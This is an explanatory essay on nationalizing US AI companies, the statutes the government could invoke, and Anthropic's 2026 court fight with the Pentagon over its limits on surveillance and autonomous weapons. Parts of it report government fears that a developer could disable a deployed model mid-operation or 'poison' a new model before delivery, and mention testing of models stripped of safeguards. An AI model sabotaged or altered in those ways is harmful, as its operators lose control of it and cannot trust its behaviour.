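Some people who want public control of AI oppose military control. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors decide the companies are not worth much. They would then split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would operate like a water or power utility, with local or regional ownership and strict rules on charges. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. The public agency they propose would take no advertising, train only on properly licensed data and stop pursuing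 artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Several of their readers doubted that the present government would run such an agency for the public good. One expected it to bring "authoritarian control" and excuse this by saying the computer had decided. The plan relies on Congress to prevent this, so its safety depends on how well Congress does its job. The condition for the plan has also not been met, since Anthropic has managed to list its shares.

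In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalizing them without waiting for a crash. He attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted. By his account, it would let regulators step in only for models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He thinks the bill shows what happens when the owners of a dangerous technology choose how much risk everyone else must bear. He would pay the owners nothing, but many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. In a follow-up, he blamed himself for the misunderstanding and thanked one of those readers for telling him that France had paid industry heavily for its nationalizations in the 1980s.

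Ackerman proposes controlling AI through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. He objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but the Act would give control to the president and the defence agencies, the people he least wants to have it. Democratic control of AI requires an institution that neither the president nor the army runs, and Ackerman doesn't describe one.

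Senator Sanders has proposed a more definite mechanism in his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would each have to pay a 50% tax once, in shares instead of cash, according to Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, take board seats and pay dividends to citizens. The argument for it is that the public paid for much of the underlying research and will bear many of the costs of disruption, yet owns none of the result. Sanders also supports a second bill that would pause advanced AI development, ban superintelligence, and make companies that break its rules forfeit their intellectual property and assets, according to Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile commentary. Neither chamber had held a hearing on it.

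Days after Sanders announced his tax, Trump endorsed a milder form of the idea. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reported that Trump spoke of giving the public "a partnership in this revolution". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked Republicans for taking up a policy they used to call socialism. Trump's officials discussed shares that companies would give up voluntarily, and mostly talked about returns, while Sanders wants the public to get votes as well.

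That difference matters more than the size of the stake. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that the government take small non-voting stakes, which would bring in money but leave every decision about limits where it is now. An ordinary tax would also raise money without making the government a shareholder, and Congress can regulate what models do by legislating for all developers at once, including those in which the government owns nothing.

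A shareholding also gives the regulator a reason to go easy on the company. The government's 10% stake in Intel grew from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*. Officials with that much money in an AI developer might hesitate to delay its next model.

### What Altman and Karp stand to gain

Two executives have said publicly that nationalization could happen, and both have business with the government. Around the time OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract, Sam Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, and that a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important, according to a summary on SoylentNews. In the same question session, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katherine Mulligan, said the company's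 contracts would not oblige it to give the Pentagon an AGI. "We control which models we deploy," she said.

OpenAI advocates a close partnership with the government. The company has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) says Anthropic stayed out of the plan. Kalash notes that a public stake could give a company political cover. It might also make the government reluctant to let OpenAI fail or to favour a rival. This does not show that Altman was insincere, but giving away a few shares would be an inexpensive way for OpenAI to avoid having many more seized.

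Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and police forces. He said that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and also snubbed the military, nationalization would obviously follow. This is a plausible prediction about public anger. But the Pentagon used Claude partly through Palantir, so Anthropic's limits also restricted what Palantir could offer its customers. Karp gains if model developers give in, and a warning about nationalization may help persuade them.

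### The costs of a state takeover

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and equity stakes. He argues that companies in a market find out which ideas work through trial and failure, while a government that co-owned AI systems would have to pick the firms, techniques and applications. He also fears for free speech, which is a more serious worry with AI than with steel or railways because many people now ask chatbots about politics, and officials who owned a chatbot could influence its answers.

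His argument is strong against a full takeover but weaker against a small non-voting stake, because officials would not have to pick anything. The historical record is also more mixed than he suggests. Government money and direction produced the space programme and much early AI research. But private companies remained free to try something else during those programmes, and a state monopoly would prevent that.

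The loss of talent is a more immediate problem. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* argues that scientists work with the government because they presume it is on the right side, and that threats and expropriation would destroy that presumption. Schneier and Sanders would put researchers on civil-service pay and let the dissatisfied leave, but experts are scarce in this field, and most of the best researchers might go. Security rules would drive out others. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Manhattan Project did recruit brilliant scientists, many of them foreign, but it could ask them to help defeat Hitler.

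Foreign customers might leave too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Buntz quotes, predicts that nobody abroad will trust an AI company that the US government partly owns, just as Americans distrust the Chinese firm Huawei.

If the government became the only buyer, developers would lose the commercial revenue that helps pay for new models, and taxpayers would have to replace it. A company with one customer would also find it hard to refuse that customer's demands. If the government became the only operator as well, it would have no rival models to compare with its own, so it could miss that its model had fallen behind or contained a hidden flaw. The agency that ran the model would also be the one judging whether it was safe. A single government project could slow down without losing customers and would have fewer copies of the weights to guard, but without outside checks the public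 might not be able to tell whether it was using those advantages.

People who want the state to control AI could see that control pass to the party they like least. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), and the presidency is up for election in 2028. One of Smith's readers warned that a future Democratic president could use the supply chain designation against SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril.

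Some of the opponents disagree less than they seem to about who should set the limits. Thompson wants new laws on surveillance and stronger oversight in place of Amodei's judgment. Thierer prefers generally applicable regulation to state ownership, and Patel would regulate particular dangerous uses. All three could accept private companies working within limits set by legislators, but Patel doesn't know how to design a regulatory system that a government couldn't use for a takeover.

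## What does US law allow the government to take?

No US statute clearly lets the president take over an AI company or order it to hand over a copy of its weights. The president has narrower powers, most of which Congress wrote with factories, cargoes or foreign suppliers in mind. Some let the government buy before anyone else, and others let it cut a company off from customers. How much further these powers go depends on how judges would read very broad phrases that hardly anyone has tested in court.

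### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from 1950, when the United States was mobilising for the Korean War. Its strongest powers are in Title I, and the simplest of these is the priority order. An agency puts a rating on a contract, and the supplier must fill that contract before any unrated one. The supplier also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so an AI developer with a rated contract could claim priority from the cloud company whose chips it rents. The detailed rules are in the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers.

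Agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software and IT services, according to law professor Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). An order for faster or more reliable access to a model, on the terms every customer gets, would therefore not be new. A company that wilfully disobeys an order commits a crime, with penalties of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. If it obeys, Section 707 of the act shields it from lawsuits by customers whose orders were delayed as a result. The statute excludes "contracts of employment" (text at FindLaw), so a priority order could not make a researcher stay.

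Title I also contains a vaguer power, allocation. The president may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" however and on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, officials used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. They have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whose work Rozenshtein draws on. Before controlling a material's circulation in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without badly disrupting normal distribution.

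Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government collect information. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers of the largest models (those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations) report their training plans and safety tests, who held the weights, and how they protected them. Owners of large computing clusters had to report those too. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the government still has the power to require such reports. Rozenshtein thinks this precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI, though requiring a report is very different from compelling a sale.

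Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but it let the powers lapse in October and November 2025. A stopgap spending act (Congressional Record, 2026) moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Trump was still using the DPA on October 22, to support oil production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The expiring parts were in force throughout the Anthropic dispute and the autumn that followed, but they will lapse after December 11 unless Congress extends them again.

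While the Defense Production Act is lapsed, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. They can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating, and Section 707 of the Act stays in force. An agency that already had a rated contract with an AI developer would be in a much better position than an agency without one.

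A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 but narrow Title I. The president could use Title I only to deal with a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The new condition would restrict the president less than it appears to, because presidents declare national emergencies freely and dozens are in force at any time. The bill's time limit might matter more, since it would let the president control the civilian distribution of a material for only one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days.

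The need for renewal also gives Congress a way to object. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the DPA, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the law against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

### Exports, foreign property and inventions

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before goods, software or technology leave the country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, so an order can cover a developer's own foreign employees. Officials can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without writing a general rule. Congress exempted these decisions from the usual statute for challenging agencies in court, but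 a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the act.

It is unclear how far export law covers a model that customers use over a network. The weights stay where they are, and only questions and answers cross the border. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated remote use of software differently from sending someone a copy. After the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, a company that lost access sued, and its case concerns what the export law covers, according to the news site SAN. Export controls only restrict transfers. A developer can lose its foreign customers because of them, but they don't require it to give the US government anything.

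The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is worded more broadly. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he may block, regulate or compel dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". Presidents mostly use this power to freeze assets. A government lawyer could argue that Anthropic's property qualifies because the company has investors from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. But a freeze doesn't give the government ownership. The act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreign parties that took part or helped.

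The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read IEEPA broadly. In February 2026 it held that the statute's power to "regulate" imports did not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the justices relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to use clear words when it gives the executive a vast new power. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that these justices saw no exception for emergency or national security laws. Their reasoning could weaken almost every ambitious reading of an old statute, including the DPA.

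Patent law lets a federal agency or its contractor use any patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can't stop them, but can sue for reasonable compensation. An agency could use this power to copy a patented training method, which the patent already makes public. But the power wouldn't give it access to model weights or the best training methods, which developers tend to keep secret.

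Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if someone applies for a patent and a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security, the patent office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The office can renew the order each year, and the inventor can claim compensation. It cannot issue an order to a developer that never applies for a patent.

### Exclusion from federal contracts

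The government can also refuse to buy from a company and require its contractors to do the same. Under Section 3252, the defence secretary can bar a supplier from bidding, exclude it when evaluating bids, or tell contractors not to use it as a subcontractor on sensitive systems. The secretary must determine in writing that this is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Congress must receive notice. The supplier gets no notice and no chance to respond.

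FASCSA can cover the whole federal government, but its procedure is slower. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, the process goes through an interagency council, gives the company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, and allows an appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. An agency may postpone the notice if it finds the matter urgent. A government-wide ban requires exclusion orders from the defence secretary, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence. The only publicly known use of either statute before the Anthropic dispute was a September 2025 order that kept Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, out of intelligence contracts.

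Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that this means covert hostile acts, such as a hidden backdoor, not a contract restriction the buyer knew about when it signed. Their reading fits the verbs in the statute. Their claim that "adversary" means only a foreign one is less certain, because Congress didn't define the word. They base it partly on the statute's weak procedural protections, arguing that Congress wouldn't have treated American companies this harshly without saying so.

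The defence secretary can try to prevent court review by limiting disclosure of his reasons on security grounds. Endrias and Rozenshtein doubt that this would stop a serious challenge. A judge can still hear constitutional claims and decide whether the secretary exceeded the statute. A secretary who has announced his reasons on social media also can't easily claim that they are secret. In 2021 a federal court blocked the Pentagon from listing two Chinese firms, Luokung and Xiaomi, as military companies because the Pentagon had not adequately justified its decisions.

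Exclusion can do enormous damage to a company, even though it transfers nothing to the state. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computing power and are also Pentagon contractors, so if the government could forbid contractors to do any business with Anthropic, it could probably shut the company down. Neither statute appears to go that far. When Congress wanted to restrict contractors' own use of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, it passed a separate law.

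### Seizure, with and without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War and with a steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to do this. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's authority must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected allowing seizures in labour disputes.

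Courts now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- **With Congress's authorisation:** the president's power is at its greatest.
- **Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power:** the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on events.
- **Against Congress's express or implied will:** his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him authority that Congress can't take away.

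Congress has authorised DPA orders for ordinary access to a model. An order to surrender the weights, with no statute to support it, would be in the zone of twilight at best. The developer's lawyers would argue that it went against Congress's will, because the original DPA included a power to requisition property and Congress let it expire in 1953. The government could answer that letting a power lapse does not forbid its use. That is true, but the requisition power was still in force in Truman's case, and he lost because he had not used it. His lawyers had called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

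One seizure law from that period survives. Under the Military Selective Service Act, the president can order "articles or materials" for the armed forces from the operator of a plant, mine or other facility, provided Congress has already authorised the purchase. If the operator refuses, the president can take possession of the facility and run it, with fair compensation for the owner. The law could conceivably apply to a data centre, but a model that answers questions over a network looks more like a service than an article. No court has considered the issue.

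Congress can go much further than the president. After President Wilson took control of the railways during the First World War, Congress passed a law in 1918 that set the terms, including payments to the owners based on their past earnings. It could pass a similar law for AI companies, or one that took only their model weights. Either law would still have to respect the constitutional rules on compensation and speech, and the ban on punishing a particular person or company by statute.

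A few bills have raised the possibility of nationalization. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, according to The Cairo Review, which describes the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 uses very similar words and would have the Energy Department develop options for Congress to consider.

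Senator Sanders' sovereign wealth fund bill would transfer shares to the public. He calls this a tax, and the government doesn't have to compensate people for taxes. A court would have to decide whether a levy on only three companies, payable in stock, counts as a tax.

### Four demands

The table applies these powers to four things an agency might want from an unwilling developer. "Priority access" means getting the ordinary product ahead of other customers. "Whole data centre" means control of the building and all its machines. "Unavailable" means the agency can't use the power to get what it wants directly, though officials might still threaten to use it. The ratings are judgments based on the statutes and the legal analysis, since no court has ruled on most of these combinations.

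| Power | Priority access | Version without restrictions | Copy of the weights | Whole data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority order | Clear | Contested | Contested | Unavailable |
| DPA allocation | Clear | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| DPA information-gathering | Unavailable | Unavailable | Contested | Unavailable |
| Export controls | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
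| IEEPA | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Patent and invention-secrecy law | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Section 3252 and FASCSA | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Military Selective Service Act | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| New act of Congress, with compensation | Clear | Contested | Clear | Clear |

The most important disagreement is over whether the Defense Production Act can compel a company to supply a product it doesn't sell. Agencies including the Department of Homeland Security have said that it can. Baker replies that if Congress had meant this, it should have said so clearly, and the major questions doctrine supports his argument. The Commerce Department's rules also let a supplier reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". This protection is weak because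 the department can direct otherwise, and it answers to the president who wants the product.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a new product. Suppose the Pentagon wants Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. Its lawyers would argue that the weights are identical, that only the terms have changed, and that the allocation power lets the president set "conditions". Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. The Commerce rules help Anthropic a little, since a supplier may normally reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government, which seems right if the developer would only have to stop objecting.

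If the Pentagon wants the refusals trained out of the model, the developer has a better case, because engineers would have to make something that doesn't exist yet. But the government can point to the DPA's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, saying that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give. The government would start from a stronger position under the DPA, because Congress wrote that law to compel companies, whereas the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that fills gaps in court procedure.

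A developer's own conduct could also weaken its case. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra models without their safeguards, so a less restricted version evidently exists, at least for testers. OpenAI could say lending a model to a safety institute isn't the same as selling it, but it could no longer say the government was asking for something nobody had built.

A developer ordered to hand over a copy of its weights wouldn't have to create anything new, but it would have to supply something it normally doesn't sell. The Commerce rules contain an exception that fits closed models unusually well. Unless the department directs otherwise, a supplier may reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A developer that has supplied weights to some customers would have a weaker claim to this exception. The government might instead call the weights "information"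 and demand them under Title VII. That argument seems weak, because Congress granted that power to help the government administer the act, not to acquire products.

The allocation power covers "facilities", so the president could perhaps reserve a data centre's capacity for defence work for a time. The government could use a priority order to buy computing time there, but the order wouldn't give it control of the data centre. Neither power transfers ownership, and it would be odd to read the allocation power as a substitute for the requisition power that Congress dropped. IEEPA is marked as contested in every column only because its language is so broad. Using it to make an American company serve the American government would be a stretch.

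Bullock expects a company that received a contested DPA order would probably comply under protest, because refusing would risk prosecution, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Judges can sometimes act on such requests within days.

### Is a model speech?

Even Congress might be unable to order a developer to retrain its model. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of articles, an order to remove the model's limits on surveillance would make the company express values it rejects. Groups that supported Anthropic in court called this "classic compelled speech", SAN reports. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithms that select what people see online are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends. The newspaper comparison also seems weaker for a model that sorts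 intercepted messages inside an intelligence agency.

Judge Rita Lin found in March 2026 that Anthropic was likely to succeed on its First Amendment claim that the government had retaliated against the company for what it said. But a court could forbid that retaliation and still allow a retraining order under a valid statute.

People who think code is speech usually cite the case of Daniel Bernstein. As a Berkeley student in the early 1990s, he wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The US government classified strong encryption as a munition, so he would have had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that his code was speech. In November 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive export list. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in 1999 that the publishing restrictions were unconstitutional,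 but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules again, and the rehearing never took place. The case ended a few years later without a final appellate ruling.

Bernstein therefore won a change in policy but left no binding appellate precedent. In 2000, another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that encryption source code can be protected speech. But programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, while weights are billions of numbers that no person can read. No court has decided whether distributing weights is protected. Rozenshtein, whom SAN also quotes, sees no reason to protect it automatically, although he would treat research papers and readable code differently.

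Bernstein's argument is strongest for a developer that wants to publish its weights. It is weaker for a developer that wants to keep them secret, because an agency that takes a copy for its own use doesn't stop the developer from saying anything. That developer would do better to rely on its property rights.

### What would the government have to pay?

Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, the government may take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation", which is normally the property's market value on the day of the taking. Ackerman's proposal to pay the owners of AI companies nothing would almost certainly violate the clause, even if Congress passed it. But the clause doesn't usually let owners keep their property, so a company can lose its weights first and then argue about the price for years.

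The Takings Clause can cover model weights even though they have no physical form. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and the agency could use that data to assess rival products and could disclose it to the public. The Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable mainly because its owner can keep it from others, so the owner can lose that value even while keeping the original data. A developer could make the same argument if the government copied its weights.

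Monsanto won only in part. For data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, it could claim compensation if the EPA broke that promise. For data it submitted later, it generally could not, because the law had changed and Monsanto knew how the EPA might use the data. Developers are joining testing programmes, and one that submits a model under a promise of secrecy likewise keeps a strong claim to compensation if the government later uses the model for something else. That claim would be weaker if Congress made handing over the weights a condition of selling a model.

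A takings claim might still succeed, because in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a grower's crop. Selling software seems closer to selling raisins than to selling pesticides, although a judge who thought frontier models were dangerous might disagree.

Taking a whole company would be very expensive. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (February 2026) valued Anthropic at $380 billion, more than twelve times the Pentagon's budget request of about $30.4 billion for all DPA activities in fiscal year 2027. That valuation is now out of date. Buying OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at their combined June valuation of nearly $4 trillion would cost more than half of what the federal government spends in a year,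 though much of SpaceX's value comes from rockets and satellites that an AI programme wouldn't need. The government would then own valuable businesses, so the net cost could be much lower, unless the staff and customers left.

Taking a copy of the weights could cost the government far less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would earn $20 billion in profit before a better one replaced it, and that 5% of this would come from federal agencies. If the government kept its copy to itself and stopped paying for access, the developer would lose about $1 billion. If the government passed the weights to a competitor, the loss could approach $20 billion. A court might instead ask what a buyer would have paid for a licence, but the weights of leading closed models aren't sold on an open market. A data centre would be easier to value because its owner has receipts for the land, the building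 and the chips. The largest would perhaps be valued at tens of billions of dollars.

Before taking a company, the government could also try to lower its price by cutting it off from federal contracts and foreign customers. Courts normally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned taking, but the owners would have to prove that the restrictions were part of the same plan. If officials had imposed them for separate and lawful reasons, the owners might have to accept the lower price.

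## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In early 2026 the government threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, then used Section 3252 and FASCSA against it instead. The Pentagon already had Claude running on classified networks and wanted to use it without limits set by Anthropic. The government never demanded the company's training code, computing power or a share of its ownership.

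### Two exceptions

Most public knowledge of the negotiations comes from the court record, which Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under looser terms than the public's. Those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials didn't treat these limits as a danger at the time. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

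In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request general policy. In a memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which it buys AI services.

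In emails to Emil Michael between December and March, Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He said Anthropic's limits on both uses came from knowing how the models fail, and that he didn't want to second-guess military operations. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose, so a more reliable model might not have ended the disagreement. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

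The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what the armed forces may do and that a supplier shouldn't add more limits. Michael also objected to having to ask permission. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Lin later treated this as an offer to make exceptions. An officer with minutes to act could reasonably see the requirement to call as giving the company a veto.

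The two sides then argued about a real operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that press reports in the court record identify it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's part in it while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might interfere next time. Before the department took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

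Anthropic could not have enforced its two limits inside Pentagon systems. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and once a model was installed there, Anthropic couldn't alter it or shut it down. Each update was a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers tested before approving. The fear that a vendor might quietly change its model therefore didn't apply to Claude Gov after installation. The Pentagon nearly had custody of the version it ran, though it had bought only the right to use it.

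### Three days in February

On February 24 Amodei met Hegseth. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

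Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since a DPA order would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and a designation would treat it as a danger. The government could coherently reply that it needed Claude on reliable terms and had no use for it otherwise. But Section 3252 is about sabotage, and it is harder to explain why the government would force a company it suspected of sabotage to build military software.

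Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that relied on it, including the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth then posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

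Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic under both Section 3252 and FASCSA on March 3. The only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation was a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operations, questioned Claude's use in one, and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the Section 3252 letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and said they were "very close here".

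OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. According to press accounts, the deal lacked the constraints Anthropic had sought, but OpenAI and the department had agreed on a "safety layer". If that phrase has its usual meaning, OpenAI would restrain its model with screening software, and the contract would permit any lawful use, as Hegseth's January memo required. In an internal memo that leaked the following week, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI.

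The order to contractors worried customers well beyond the military, and more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Why there were two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two statutes have different routes of appeal. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that a company excluded under FASCSA has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court in San Francisco, where it also challenged the two social media posts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) stresses that neither court was reviewing the other's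 decisions.

### Judge Lin's rulings in California

On March 26 Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed on April 2 but didn't ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

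Lin gave her final judgment on August 27 without a trial, because the parties didn't dispute the facts that mattered. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, which is close to what Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted in the spring. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them for months. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or insisting stubbornly on contract terms.

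By then the government had dropped the most alarming claim in Michael's memo, that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. He repeated it in a declaration on March 17, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers had settled on the fear that Anthropic might "poison" a new model before delivering it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

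Lin also found serious procedural faults. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The statute also required Hegseth to discuss less intrusive measures in his letters to Congress, but he wrote only that none were reasonably available. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, and that the designation was arbitrary as well as outside the statute.

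The judge held that due process required the government to warn Anthropic and hear its answer before branding it a security risk and barring it from federal work. The government could have skipped the warning and hearing in a real emergency, but she saw no evidence of one. A hearing would also have helped, since Anthropic could have explained in a few minutes that it had no access to installed models.

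Anthropic's free speech claim depended on the government's motive. The company had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment, and the government could win by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had stayed silent. Lin noted that the two restrictions had caused no alarm for two years. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk from before the dispute became public. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed its conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

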